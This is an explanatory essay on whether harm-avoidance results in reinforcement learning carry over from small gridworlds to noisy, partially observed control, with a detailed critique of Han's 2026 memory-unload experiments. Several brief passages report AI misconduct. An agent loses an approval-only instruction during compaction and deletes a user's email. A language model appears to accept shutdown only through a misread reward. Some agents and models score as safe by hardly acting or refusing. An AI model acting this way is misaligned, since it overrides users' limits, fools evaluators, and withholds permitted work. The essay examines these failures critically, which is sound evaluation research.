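# Transfer of harm-avoidance results from small simulated worlds to high-dimensional, partially observed control

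## Harm avoidance in small worlds and in partially observed control

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Harm avoidance is the problem of getting the system to reach its goal without breaking, burning or injuring anything on the way. Researchers usually test a method first in a small world, a simulated environment with few states and actions, often a board of squares that the system sees in full. A household robot, by contrast, sees through a camera, never has the whole room in view, and may not know which objects are dangerous. A finding transfers if the effect keeps its direction and stays large enough to be useful when the environment or the system becomes larger or harder. Whether it transfers depends a good deal on what the small world left out.

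### A robot, a room and a hot stove

Suppose a robot must cross a room to a door without touching a hot stove. In the simplest version the room is a board of 25 squares. The robot is the agent: it takes in information and chooses actions. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define with four parts:

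- a set of states (here, the squares on which the robot might stand)
- a set of actions (a move in each of four directions)
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, since a wheel may slip
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. For this room, a policy can be drawn as 25 arrows, and a person can check each one by eye. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

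The stove is a hazard, meaning a state or action that causes harm whether or not the reward reflects it. Suppose reaching the door earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The short path takes six steps and passes the stove, which the agent has a one-in-ten chance of touching. A safe detour takes eight steps. With no penalty for touching the stove, the short path scores 44 and the detour 42, so an agent that maximises reward takes the short path and burns itself on about one trip in ten.

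The designer could subtract a penalty *p* for each touch. The short path is then worth 44 − 0.1*p*, so the detour is worth more once *p* exceeds 20. But the designer needed to know the path lengths and the slip rate to calculate that threshold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to penalties because nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

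The constrained MDP has been proposed as the standard alternative. It counts harm in a separate signal, called cost, and sets an upper limit, called the budget, on the expected total cost. If each touch has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05 touches per crossing, the best policy takes the short path half of the time, for an average reward of 43 and an average cost of exactly 0.05. Because the budget limits an average, an agent can stay within it and still occasionally touch the stove, unless the designer sets the budget to zero.

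Designers still have to specify the cost function, and an error in it can make an agent unsafe, just as an error in the reward can. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule against hitting people should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

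### The same room through a camera

If the robot has a camera instead of the board, it has to infer the true condition of the room, including where it stands and whether the stove is on. This condition is now a latent state, and a hot stove and a cold one may produce the same picture. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two parts to the four above: a set of observations, and an observation function that gives the probability of each observation for a given action and resulting state.

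A robot that maps its latest picture straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks alike, so it needs some memory. Kaelbling and colleagues condense that memory into a belief state, which is a probability for every possible latent state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

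Here T is the transition function and O the observation function. The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front reweights it by how likely the agent's observation is in that state. Their example is a row of four squares. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary square. After one step east with no goal in sight, its belief in the first, second and fourth squares is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has largely worked out where it is from its moves and from not seeing the goal.

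Partially observed control means choosing actions over time when each observation reveals only part of the latent state. In a POMDP, every action can change the world and also provide information, so the agent acts in a closed loop where its actions affect what it observes and faces next. A program that labels a fixed set of photographs is not in such a loop, because a wrong label does not alter the next photograph.

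Adding a budget gives the constrained POMDP, in which the agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c the cost and d the budget. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, work through a case close to the robot's. Their agent crosses a 7×7 board with unsafe squares in it. It never learns its position. It receives one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe, goal), and one time in ten the label is a random draw. Each step spent on an unsafe square costs 1, and the budget is 0.692 in discounted terms. They computed three reference policies using full knowledge of how the board works:

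| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden, budget applies | 3.43 | 0.68 |
| Position hidden, no budget | 3.90 | 1.30 |
| Position visible, budget applies | 4.16 | 0.69 |

Removing the safety budget raises the agent's reward by 0.47 and nearly doubles the harm. Letting the agent see its position raises reward by 0.73 with almost no change in harm, so on this board the agent loses more reward from not seeing its position than from the safety budget. The agent that cannot see its position also behaves more cautiously. From some unsafe squares it heads for the edge of the board, whereas the agent that can see its position would use the central corridor.

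Memory makes a large difference when the agent has to learn its policy. With only the current label, the learning algorithm averaged a reward of 1.60 and overshot the budget by 0.68. With a window covering the last four steps, the average reward rose to 3.33 and the overshoot fell to 0.24.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) applies the same equations to a set of tasks built on the video game Doom, where each observation is a colour image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. Each frame contains 57,600 numbers, compared with one label out of five in the small world. The shared equations make the two settings formally comparable, but they give no reason to expect a method to work equally well in both.

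### AI Safety Gridworlds

The best-known collection of small worlds for this purpose is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind. It has nine levels on boards of at most 10×10 squares, where the agent moves up, down, left or right. In most levels the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Only one of the nine levels hides any part of the state from the agent.

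Each level has two scoring rules. The agent observes and learns from a reward function R. The performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent, measures whether it reaches the goal safely, as the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a level a specification problem if R and R* differ, because the reward omits something that matters. If the two are identical, they call it a robustness problem, and the difficulty is doing well under altered or hostile conditions.

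The box-pushing level is a specification problem. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. R does not depend on where the box ends up, but R* subtracts 5 points if the box is against a continuous wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

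In the lava level, R and R* agree, so the agent can learn from its reward that lava is bad. It trains on a single layout, in which a bridge leads past a lake of lava, and is tested on one where the bridge has moved by one square. An agent could cope with the change by sensing the lava as it moves, or by learning a route in training that stays as far from the lava as possible, which it could then follow without sensing.

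Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each level. Both pushed the box regardless of whether the move could be undone. On the shifted lava board, where a direct crossing scores well above zero, A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

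The agent failed on the box level because it had no information from which it could have learned that the corner was bad. It failed on the lava level despite having the information, because what it had learned did not generalize to a board that differed by one square.

### Why researchers start small

Experiments in small worlds need little computing power, so they are easy to repeat. Zaccaria and colleagues ran theirs on a single desktop computer and evaluated each setting over 20,000 episodes. Because a learning algorithm's results vary a lot from run to run, researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of a run. Leike and colleagues used 20 seeds per level and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C sometimes collapsed during training. Even on a small board, getting the algorithms to maximise the visible reward took considerable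 tuning.

On a board with 49 squares, the experimenter can also compute how much reward a near-perfect policy would earn and how much harm it would do. Those figures show how far a learned policy falls short, but nobody has them for a kitchen.

Small worlds also make ablations easier to interpret. In an ablation, or lesion, the experimenter removes or disables one component of an agent to see what changes. Each version of the agent is an arm of the experiment. If two arms share all their code except for one switch, and only one of them touches the stove, the switch caused the difference. In the 25-square room, the experimenter can also list every square where the robot's choice changed. Han (2026) builds every arm from such switches in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, a study of a minimal agent that learns to avoid a harmful action. Han argues that small worlds make lesions interpretable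 and that the effect does not depend on the world being small. The second claim needs to be tested in a harder world.

### What small worlds usually leave out

Han names three difficulties that such a test should add. All of them appear once the robot has a camera.

A robot's camera observations are noisier and higher-dimensional than those in a small simulated world. A grid world can label one square "stove", but a camera shows the stove as a patch of pixels that changes with the light, the angle and the steam. The robot must learn which of the many pixel values matter before it can avoid any hazard, and it can act unsafely if it misreads the scene.

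On most boards, the agent immediately sees the result of every move. In the kitchen, the robot can change the latent state, and with it the danger it faces, without directly seeing the change. For example, its arm may brush a dial and turn on the stove, and the next picture may look the same as the last.

The five labels on Zaccaria's board include "unsafe" and "near-hazard", so the designers have already identified the hazards for the agent. A robot without such labels must discover hazards itself, for example by touching a hot stove, and the damage may show up only later. In Han's harder task, the harmful action changes with the context and also gives the highest immediate reward.

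A small world can include any of the three difficulties, but most of the well-known ones do not. Zaccaria's board has small versions of the first two, since its labels are noisy and every move changes a hidden position.

### Whether failure in a gridworld counts against a method

Leike and colleagues offer their levels as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a simple board is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. On this view, a failure should be decisive because a sound method ought to work in the easy case too, but a pass proves little. They acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence.

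That argument assumes that the board is an easier version of the rich world. A board can also lack cues or structure that the rich world has and that a method relies on. If a method learns what people want from a steady stream of corrections, its failure on a board where nobody is present to give any would reflect the missing input.

A DeepMind experiment offers some evidence for this objection, though it tested instruction-following rather than harm. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained the same agent design on one task in two environments. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven on the bed when told to. On a 9×9 board seen whole from above, it succeeded on 40% of test trials. In a simulated 3D room seen in first person,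 it succeeded on 63%, although the room required far more actions per task. When the researchers changed only the board's view, to a 5×5 window centred on the agent, accuracy rose to 60%, so most of the board's disadvantage came from the fixed overhead view.

Each condition had only five trained agents, and 63% is not a strong result. In a second task, which tested new combinations of colour and shape, the 3D advantage was six percentage points and not statistically significant. Still, the result is enough to show that the simpler world can be harder to generalise from. It also suggests that part of the failure on the lava level may come from its format, which combines a fixed overhead view with a single training layout. Rerunning the level with an agent-centred window would be an easy way to check.

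The box-pushing failure is much harder to explain away, because the agent had no signal about the harm and no built-in reason to prefer reversible moves, and a better camera would provide neither. So a failure on a board refutes a method when the board contains everything the method needs to work. A failure that depends on how the agent perceives the board, or on how few boards it has seen, is weaker evidence and needs a second test.

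Passing scores need the same scrutiny, because an agent can score well for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that a language model appeared to accept being switched off in one of the 2017 levels because it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

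## A worked case: an agent that still avoids harm after its memory is cleared

In June 2026 Haoliang Han, of China Pharmaceutical University, published experiments testing whether an agent that has learned to avoid a harmful action still avoids it after losing its record of the events it learned from. The first tests used small worlds. A later one used a larger world with noisy observations, a hidden state and unlabeled hazards. Few studies test the same mechanism in both kinds of world.

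Agents in everyday use routinely lose memory. An agent built on a language model can work with only a limited amount of text, and when the text exceeds that limit, software replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Summer Yue described asking an agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete but do nothing until she approved. The instruction had worked on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The instruction was lost, and the agent started deleting her email. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured this kind of loss in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. On 20 real agent configurations, the compaction prompt of the programming agent Claude Code kept 53% of the safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after five.

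Han's agent is far simpler than these and uses no language. It stores what it has learned about harm in its parameters, separately from its record of events, so it can keep what it learned after the record is cleared.

### How the agent chooses

On each trial the agent observes a context and picks one of a few actions. It scores each action *a* by the rule

Q(a) = comfort(a) − cost(a) − λ · Vio(a)

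and favours the action with the highest score. Comfort is the immediate benefit of the action and cost its immediate price. Vio is a learned risk predictor: it estimates how much the action will damage the agent's "integrity", a number that stands for the agent's own condition. The weight λ sets how much predicted damage counts against comfort.

Suppose a harmful action has a comfort of 1.0, a safe one has 0.6, and each has a cost of 0.1. Let λ be 1. A new agent predicts no damage from either action, so it scores them 0.9 and 0.5 and takes the harmful one. It switches to the safe action once it predicts more than 0.4 damage from the harmful one. At a predicted damage of 0.7, for example, the harmful action scores only 0.2.

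The last term of the rule does the same job as the penalty for touching the stove, except that the agent estimates the danger of each action from experience. The designer still chooses λ and supplies the integrity signal the agent learns from. If a kind of harm does not lower integrity, the agent cannot learn about it through Vio. In these experiments the harm falls on the agent, and Han reports rates of "self-preserving" choices. The experiments do not cover cases such as a household robot burning a person without damaging itself.

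### Two stores and a gate

The agent has a fast store of recent episodes and a slow store of parameters that change slightly after each qualifying event. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, traces this division to a 1995 neuroscience theory by McClelland and colleagues, in which the hippocampus quickly records specific events and the neocortex slowly consolidates what they have in common.

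Han's central manipulation, "unload", empties the fast store and lets any leftover neural activity fade. If the agent still makes the safe choice afterwards, the slow parameters must be producing that choice. One control arm resets those parameters as well.

Han's decision rule has no separate term for episodes, and the paper does not explain how they affect the agent's choice before the unload. Another damage-avoiding agent, in *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (2026), uses episodes directly to estimate risk. It typically retrieves the five past episodes most similar to the present situation and averages the damage that followed, giving closer matches more weight. An agent that relied only on such lookups could not estimate risk after its episodes were cleared.

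In Han's agent, a credit value *c* controls how far each event changes the slow parameters θ:

c = Own × Agency × Salience

θ ← θ + η · c · ∇Φ

Own indicates whether the event belongs to the agent. Agency measures how much the agent's action caused it, and Salience measures the size of the outcome. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and ∇Φ is the direction the event would move the parameters.

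The rule multiplies the three factors, so a zero in any one of them blocks the update. For example, a robot might open a drawer just as someone else switches on the stove, and get burned. Own and Salience are both 1, but Agency is 0, so the credit is 0 and the robot stores nothing. If the rule averaged the factors instead, the credit would be 2/3, and the robot would learn that opening drawers causes burns.

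### What agency gain measures

The Agency factor builds on work by Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*. Ye trains two predictors of the next observation that differ only in whether they receive the agent's action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

A positive value means that knowing the action helps predict what comes next. Ye's world consists of four fluctuating signals, one of which the agent can shift. The network has fewer than 100,000 parameters. Knowing the action reduced prediction error by 84% on average over five seeds. An undated preprint, *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information*, defines an almost identical index and reports a critical delay between movement and sensation at which the attribution collapses.

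A high agency gain is not enough to show that an agent has learned a structured policy. In one run, the gain was 98.8% while the agent was acting at random and 80.7% after it had learned such a policy. Ye therefore also feeds the action-aware predictor a zero in place of the real action and measures how much its error grows. The error grew 17-fold under the learned policy and not at all in the earlier phase, although Ye attributes the earlier result to the untrained policy's very small actions. When Ye trained the policy directly to increase agency gain, the agent settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared.

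The measure has also been hard to apply in a richer world, a two-dimensional grid. An agent moving at random there could still distinguish its own effects from other changes, but Ye tried five versions of an agent meant to learn purposeful movement, and all five failed.

Han adapts the idea by giving each action its own predictor of what usually follows. After acting, the agent treats a change as its own doing if the predictor for the action it took had a lower error than the best alternative. Han's version of agency gain is 0.50 at chance, whereas Ye's is zero when the action carries no information, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

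### Results in the small worlds

Han's main small-world agent runs on simulated spiking neurons, which accumulate input, leak some of it away and fire when they cross a threshold. Its slow store is the set of weights that turn the neurons' firing into a prediction. Averaged over 50 seeds, the agent's rate of self-preserving choices was 0.96 before its stored episodes were cleared and 0.92 afterward. When Han also reset the risk predictor, the rate fell to 0.00. The avoidance therefore came from the slow weights and could continue without the stored episodes.

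The agent only slightly preferred the safe action, however. Han computes a "basin depth", roughly the amount by which the safe action outscores the best alternative. It was +0.13 both after learning and after the unload, compared with −0.74 in the control. Learning had moved the agent only a little past the point where it switches to the safe action, so a modest error in the risk estimate could switch it back.

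A second experiment, the "agency bridge", addresses the objection that the full agent might simply be better at recognising its own effects. Han rebuilt Ye's comparison of predictors and ran two arms that differed only in whether credit could change the slow parameters. Agency gain was about 0.83 in both arms (the difference was 0.003, with an interval that included zero). After Han emptied the memory, the self-preserving rate was 1.00 with slow updates and 0.00 without them (40 seeds). This rules out the objection, but the arm without slow updates had stored nothing outside that memory, so it could hardly have retained the behaviour.

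Arms that keep updating the slow store but select different events are more informative. In one such test, Han gave the agent 300 events that deserved credit and 900 distractors, each of which failed one of the three conditions and favoured a wrong action. The learning rate was 0.02. The arithmetic is simple:

- If the factors multiply, the distractors earn nothing and the good events add about 300 × 0.02 = 6 in favour of the right action. Han measured +5.70.
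- If the factors are averaged, the distractors earn 2/3 each and add about 900 × 2/3 × 0.02 = 12 in favour of the wrong one. The net result is about −6, and Han measured −6.19.

Han acknowledges that the close match only checks the code, because the totals follow from the update rule. Multiplication's advantage over averaging also depends on the mix of events, since averaging favours the right action too once good events make up more than about 40% of the total. On spiking neurons, where the sums are not exact, multiplication favoured the right action in all 50 seeds and averaging in none.

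The gate also preserved what the agent had learned on earlier tasks. Han trained agents on eight tasks in a row, mixing misleading coincidences about the earlier tasks into each new one. After Han cleared the stored episodes, the multiplying agent averaged 0.88 across all eight tasks. Agents that relied on storing or replaying past episodes had done well until then, but fell to near chance. An agent whose gate admitted events at random, at a matched rate, ended below chance because the coincidences consistently pointed to a wrong action.

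In another experiment, an agent lived through one continuous history in which a method that had worked became harmful. Han disabled the agency gate in one arm and scrambled ownership in another. While their episodes were intact, both damaged arms did harm at a rate of 0.01, the same as the full agent, and used the new method about as often, so testing them only with memory intact would not have revealed the damage. After the unload, the full agent scored 1.00 on retained self-preservation and the damaged arms scored 0.00.

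### The larger world

Han's scale-up replaces the labelled context with 24 noisy numbers that reveal only part of a latent state. Each action perturbs the latent state, which affects the next observation. In each of six contexts, one of five actions is harmful, and the agent has to discover which.

This task is harder than the earlier ones but still small. A single frame in the Doom-based tasks of HASARD is 2,400 times larger, and a household robot would face far more than six situations.

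After the unload, the full agent's self-preserving rate was 0.74. The ablated arms scored 0.00, including one that could detect its own agency just as well but made no slow updates. Han gives the chance rate as 0.20. The seed-by-seed paired difference between the arms was +0.739, with a 95% interval from 0.717 to 0.760 over 50 seeds.

The interval is narrow, but it reflects random variation within one designed world, not variation between worlds. The score is lower than the 0.92 and 1.00 of the small worlds, and because Han introduced all the difficulties together, it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

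Han cites this result to answer the objection that the whole study is a toy. The result shows that the full agent can learn something useful from noisy observations and retain it, but the contrast with the ablated agents is much less impressive than it looks.

### Why the ablated arms score zero

An agent whose risk predictor is empty ranks actions by comfort minus cost. Since the harmful action gives the highest short-term reward, the agent will keep choosing it across contexts, whether there are 24 observations or 24,000. The zero probably follows from the decision rule and Han's reward setup.

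Other figures in the paper support the same conclusion. An agent that had only lost its knowledge of the hazards, and had no preference among actions, would choose at random and score 0.20. A score of 0.00 requires a consistent preference for wrong actions, and the basin depth of −0.74 in the spiking control is such a preference. The reported rate of 0.00 is well below chance, although Han writes at one point that resetting the predictor brings behaviour down to chance.

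The ablation shows that the avoidance depends on the learned risk term. This finding is modest because the agent's rule has no other term for future damage, so the avoidance was unlikely to continue without it.

Having several ablated arms adds less support than it seems to. In one of Han's earlier spiking tests, an agent with no internal copy of its own commands had an agency reading of exactly zero. Under a rule that multiplies by this reading, such an agent stores nothing. Disabling the agency signal then has the same effect as switching off slow updates, because both leave the risk predictor empty. If the arms of the scale-up work this way, their zeros should count as one result.

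An ablated agent can choose the harmful action every time only if it knows which action is most comfortable in each of the six contexts. If it had to infer this from noisy observations, it would make some mistakes. A score of exactly zero therefore suggests that the decision rule receives the comfort values directly and that the noise affects only the risk predictor. A real robot would have to infer both comfort and risk from noisy observations.

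A fairer control would give all five actions the same average comfort in every context. An agent without a risk predictor would then have no reason to prefer the harmful action and should score at chance. If the full agent performed as before, the paired difference would shrink from 0.739 towards 0.54, the difference between the full agent's score and the stated chance rate.

### What a score of 0.74 means

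The stated chance rate raises a problem of its own. If one action in five is harmful, an agent that chooses at random avoids it 80% of the time. A chance rate of 0.20 therefore implies a stricter measure of success than avoiding harm, and the main text does not define one. The 0.74 means something different under each possible definition:

| What counts as success | Random choice scores | Meaning of 0.74 | Meaning of 0.00 |
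|---|---|---|---|
| Any action except the harmful one | 0.80 | Harm on 26% of trials | Harm on every trial |
| One particular best action | 0.20 | Best action on 74% of trials, harm on 0–26% | Never the best action, harm rate unknown |
| No harm in any of the six contexts | 0.26 | Harm avoided about 95% of the time in each context | At least one harmful choice in every set of six |

Only the definition with one best action fits the stated 0.20. It also suits this agent, because the decision rule should favour the most comfortable safe action. By that definition, the agent has learned a good deal, because it picks the right action out of five about three times in four.

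Even so, the harm rate remains unknown. If every mistake were harmful, the rate would be 26%, which is worse than the 20% of an agent choosing at random. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other four actions, it would be 6.5%. An even spread is unlikely because the harmful action is the most comfortable one, and an agent that underestimates the risk will tend to pick it.

The definition in the first row would apply if Han had labelled the chance of picking the harmful action as the chance of success. The full agent would then avoid harm less often than random choice does, and it would outperform the ablated arms only because they do even worse. This seems less likely than the strict definition, but the published figures do not rule it out. A count of how often each arm chose each of the five actions would show which definition Han used, and the experiment must already have produced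 the data for this.

### Delayed harm and unreleased code

If a robot knocks the stove's dial several minutes before anything burns, it has to work out which of its many movements was to blame. Han's worlds also delay the damage, but each trial contains a single action, and the agent attributes the damage to that action. Han states that the study does not show credit assignment across several actions. Actions in the larger world do change what the agent observes next, but the agent never has to trace harm back through a sequence of its own choices. Having to do so is a large part of what makes partially observed control difficult.

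Han had not released the code when the paper appeared, but promised to do so on journal publication and offered review copies on request. The missing code matters more than usual because it would easily show how success was defined and where the comfort values came from. Ye, whose code is public, has since corrected errors in two of the comparison methods in the first version of Ye's paper.

In prototypes of two experiments, some ablated arms had scripted outcomes, meaning that the experimenter had written in the result. Han disclosed this, excluded those prototypes as evidence and rebuilt the experiments so that arms differ only in their switches or in the form of the credit rule. This makes the remaining results more credible, but it does not help with the zeros in the larger world, since an outcome can be inevitable without being scripted.

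### Whether the lesions stayed interpretable

The larger experiment tests whether the effect holds outside small worlds, but not Han's separate claim that small worlds make lesions interpretable.

For the small spiking agent, Han displays the learned risk table and the decision values behind each choice. A reader can see which entry changed when Han reset the predictor, and why the agent's choice changed with it. For the larger world, Han reports self-preserving rates and agency gain. Neither measure shows whether a person could still inspect the risk predictor to find what it had learned about a given context and predict what the agent would do without it.

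Han could easily have tested that by checking how well the predictor's 30 estimates for typical observations (six contexts times five actions) forecast the agent's choices under noise. This would still have been a favourable case, because Han designed the component and knew its purpose before removing it.

### The same idea in language models

Han has also tried a related gate on larger agents, though not on harm. The companion paper, *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (Han, 2026), gives language models a stream of 200 events per simulated user that mixes reminders of a lasting goal with distractions and contrary requests. The gate multiplies a measure of surprise by a measure of relevance to the user's goals. Events that pass it go into a small set of trainable weights attached to the model. The unload clears the model's working text but leaves a searchable archive of past events.

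On GPT-2, an early and small language model, the gated version followed the user's goal in 0.900 of the tests after the unload. A version that relied on searching the archive managed 0.394. To find out whether the choice of events mattered, Han compared the gate with one that admitted the same number of events at random:

| Model | Selective gate, after unload | Random gate, after unload |
|---|---|---|
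| GPT-2 | 0.763 | 0.619 |
| TinyLlama | 0.581 | 0.569 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.312 | 0.681 |

The advantage nearly disappeared on TinyLlama, which is larger than GPT-2, and reversed on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, the selective gate did worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Han attributes the reversal to overly strong updates. The system took five training steps each time it wrote to its weights. Han argues that this was too many for Mistral-7B, and that a gate that selects goal-related events concentrates the damage on them. The explanation is plausible, and the selective gate's recovery to 0.775 with two steps supports it. But Han ran the comparison with random selection only at five steps, so the random gate might also have improved with two. Whether choosing the right events still helps in a model of that size remains untested.

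## Designing a test that shows which difficulty breaks the result

Han's larger world introduced noise, a hidden state and unlabelled hazards all at once, so any one of them, or a combination, could have caused the fall from 1.00 to 0.74. A better test switches each difficulty on and off separately and repeats the comparison in many worlds.

### Writing the claim as a contrast

"The effect persists in larger worlds" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies two arms, a measure, an effect size and a class of worlds. For example, one could claim that in worlds drawn from a given generator, after the full agent's memory is cleared, the percentage of trials in which it does harm is at least 20 points lower than for an agent whose gate admits events at random, and it completes the task about as often.

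The random gate is a useful comparison because an agent with one still learns something, whereas Han's ablated agents had probably stored nothing. Counting harm directly avoids uncertainty about what "self-preserving" means. The minimum size for the difference matters because, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The generator is a program that draws new worlds at random within stated limits, and the claim covers only worlds within those limits.

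### Eight cells instead of two

A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors' settings. With three difficulties and two settings each, there are eight combinations, or cells:

- The observation is either a short, exact label or a long, noisy vector.
- The agent's actions either leave the latent state alone or change it.
- The observation either marks the harmful action, or the agent has to discover it.

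Each switch must change only one difficulty. If the exact label also revealed the latent state, for instance, switching to it would remove the partial observability along with the noise. Some test worlds already have switches of this kind. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides fully and partially observable versions of each game. The maze environment in Gavenski and Rodrigues's *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) has variants with partial observability and with icy floors as hazards.

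The values below are invented to show how to read such a design, although the first and last match Han's figures. Each value is the full agent's score minus the score of the arm without slow updates.

| Actions change the latent state | Hazards | Exact label (invented) | Noisy vector (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Marked | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Yes | Marked | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| No | To be discovered | 0.94 | 0.78 |
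| Yes | To be discovered | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The main effect of a difficulty is the average change from switching it on, across all settings of the other two. The noisy column averages 0.85 and the exact column 0.95, so the main effect of noise is −0.10. The same calculation gives −0.12 for discovery and −0.04 for the changing latent state. These add up to the whole fall of 0.26, which makes it look as though three separate problems each cause part of it.

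That reading leaves out the interaction between noise and discovery, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Noise causes a fall of 0.04 when the hazards are marked and 0.16 when the agent has to discover them. The difference of 0.12 is nearly half of the total fall. This imaginary agent copes well with noise alone and with discovery alone, but it struggles to learn what is dangerous from noisy observations. Either marking the hazards or removing the noise would recover most of the loss.

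Adding the difficulties one at a time would give a misleading answer, because whichever came last would seem to be what broke the result. The final step would be a fall of 0.18 if discovery came last and 0.16 if noise came last.

Another calculation needs only five of the eight cells, but it cannot identify which difficulties interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which applies a factorial design to prompts for language models, uses this calculation. It adds up the factors' separate effects to predict their combined result, then compares the prediction with the observed result. Here the prediction is 1.00 − 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.86, which is 0.12 above the observed 0.74.

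### Graded steps

Testing a difficulty at only two settings can show that a result breaks, but not at what point. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025) reports on an agent that moves between viewpoints to judge whether two objects are the same. With the space divided into 6 cells, a standard algorithm reached 94.1% accuracy. With continuous movement it scored 0%, often because it never gave an answer. The algorithm also failed in the intermediate versions, which had up to 96 cells, so the failure began well before movement became continuous. A reader who saw only the first two results would have blamed continuous movement.

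Each increase in difficulty should change only one thing. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives each task in its simulated robot benchmark three levels of difficulty. In one task, each level requires a spider-like robot to keep one more leg off the ground, so difficulty increases along a single scale. In another, higher levels shrink the goals and add more hazards of more kinds, so a worse result at a higher level has several possible causes.

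Intermediate settings also help when the hardest setting is too hard to be informative. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced sensor readings with camera images, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even one that ignored safety. Results on those five tasks cannot show whether harm avoidance transfers, because no agent learned to do the tasks.

Scores at the easy end of the scale can also mislead, because an agent scoring 1.00 may lose much of its margin for error before its score changes. Reporting a measure of that margin, such as Han's basin depth, would show the loss.

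### Reference agents

A harm rate means little without other agents for comparison. The first reference point is a random policy. Running one is safer than calculating its score, as the confusion over Han's chance rate shows. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) ran a random policy on a task where the agent must pick up a ball on a 7×7 board. The policy succeeded on 15.6% of one set of maps and 14.1% of another.

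The second reference is a policy that does nothing, so it never touches the stove and never reaches the door. Trained agents can drift towards this behaviour. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a safe baseline that had catastrophes in only 2% of episodes on unseen racing maps. Its average return there was about 0.10, compared with about 40 in training, so it had barely moved.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in a driving simulator. On the hard maps, a new method reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had zero cost and very low return, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, and most of those episodes came from two of the ten training seeds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cars that hardly drove. The paper also cites a correlation of −0.995 between return and cost across runs as a sign of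 reduced movement, but reduced movement would tend to produce a positive correlation, since a car that stands still has both low cost and low return.

Refusing is the equivalent of doing nothing for an agent that follows instructions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, adds harmless instructions to its dangerous ones so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

The third reference agent receives the true latent state. If it also scores 0.74 in the hardest cell, poor perception is not the problem. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, use such an agent as a ceiling and an agent without memory as a floor. A test of memory is informative only if the first agent outscores the second. For the game Battleship, they add an intermediate agent that sees a record of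 all its previous shots but not the enemy ships. An agent with good memory should match this intermediate agent, but memory cannot reveal where the ships are.

The performance of an agent that sees the latent state is not always an upper limit. In several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that agents with memory and partial information did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state, so the type of network mattered more than the missing information. The agent with the latent state should therefore have the same network, including its memory, as the agent under test.

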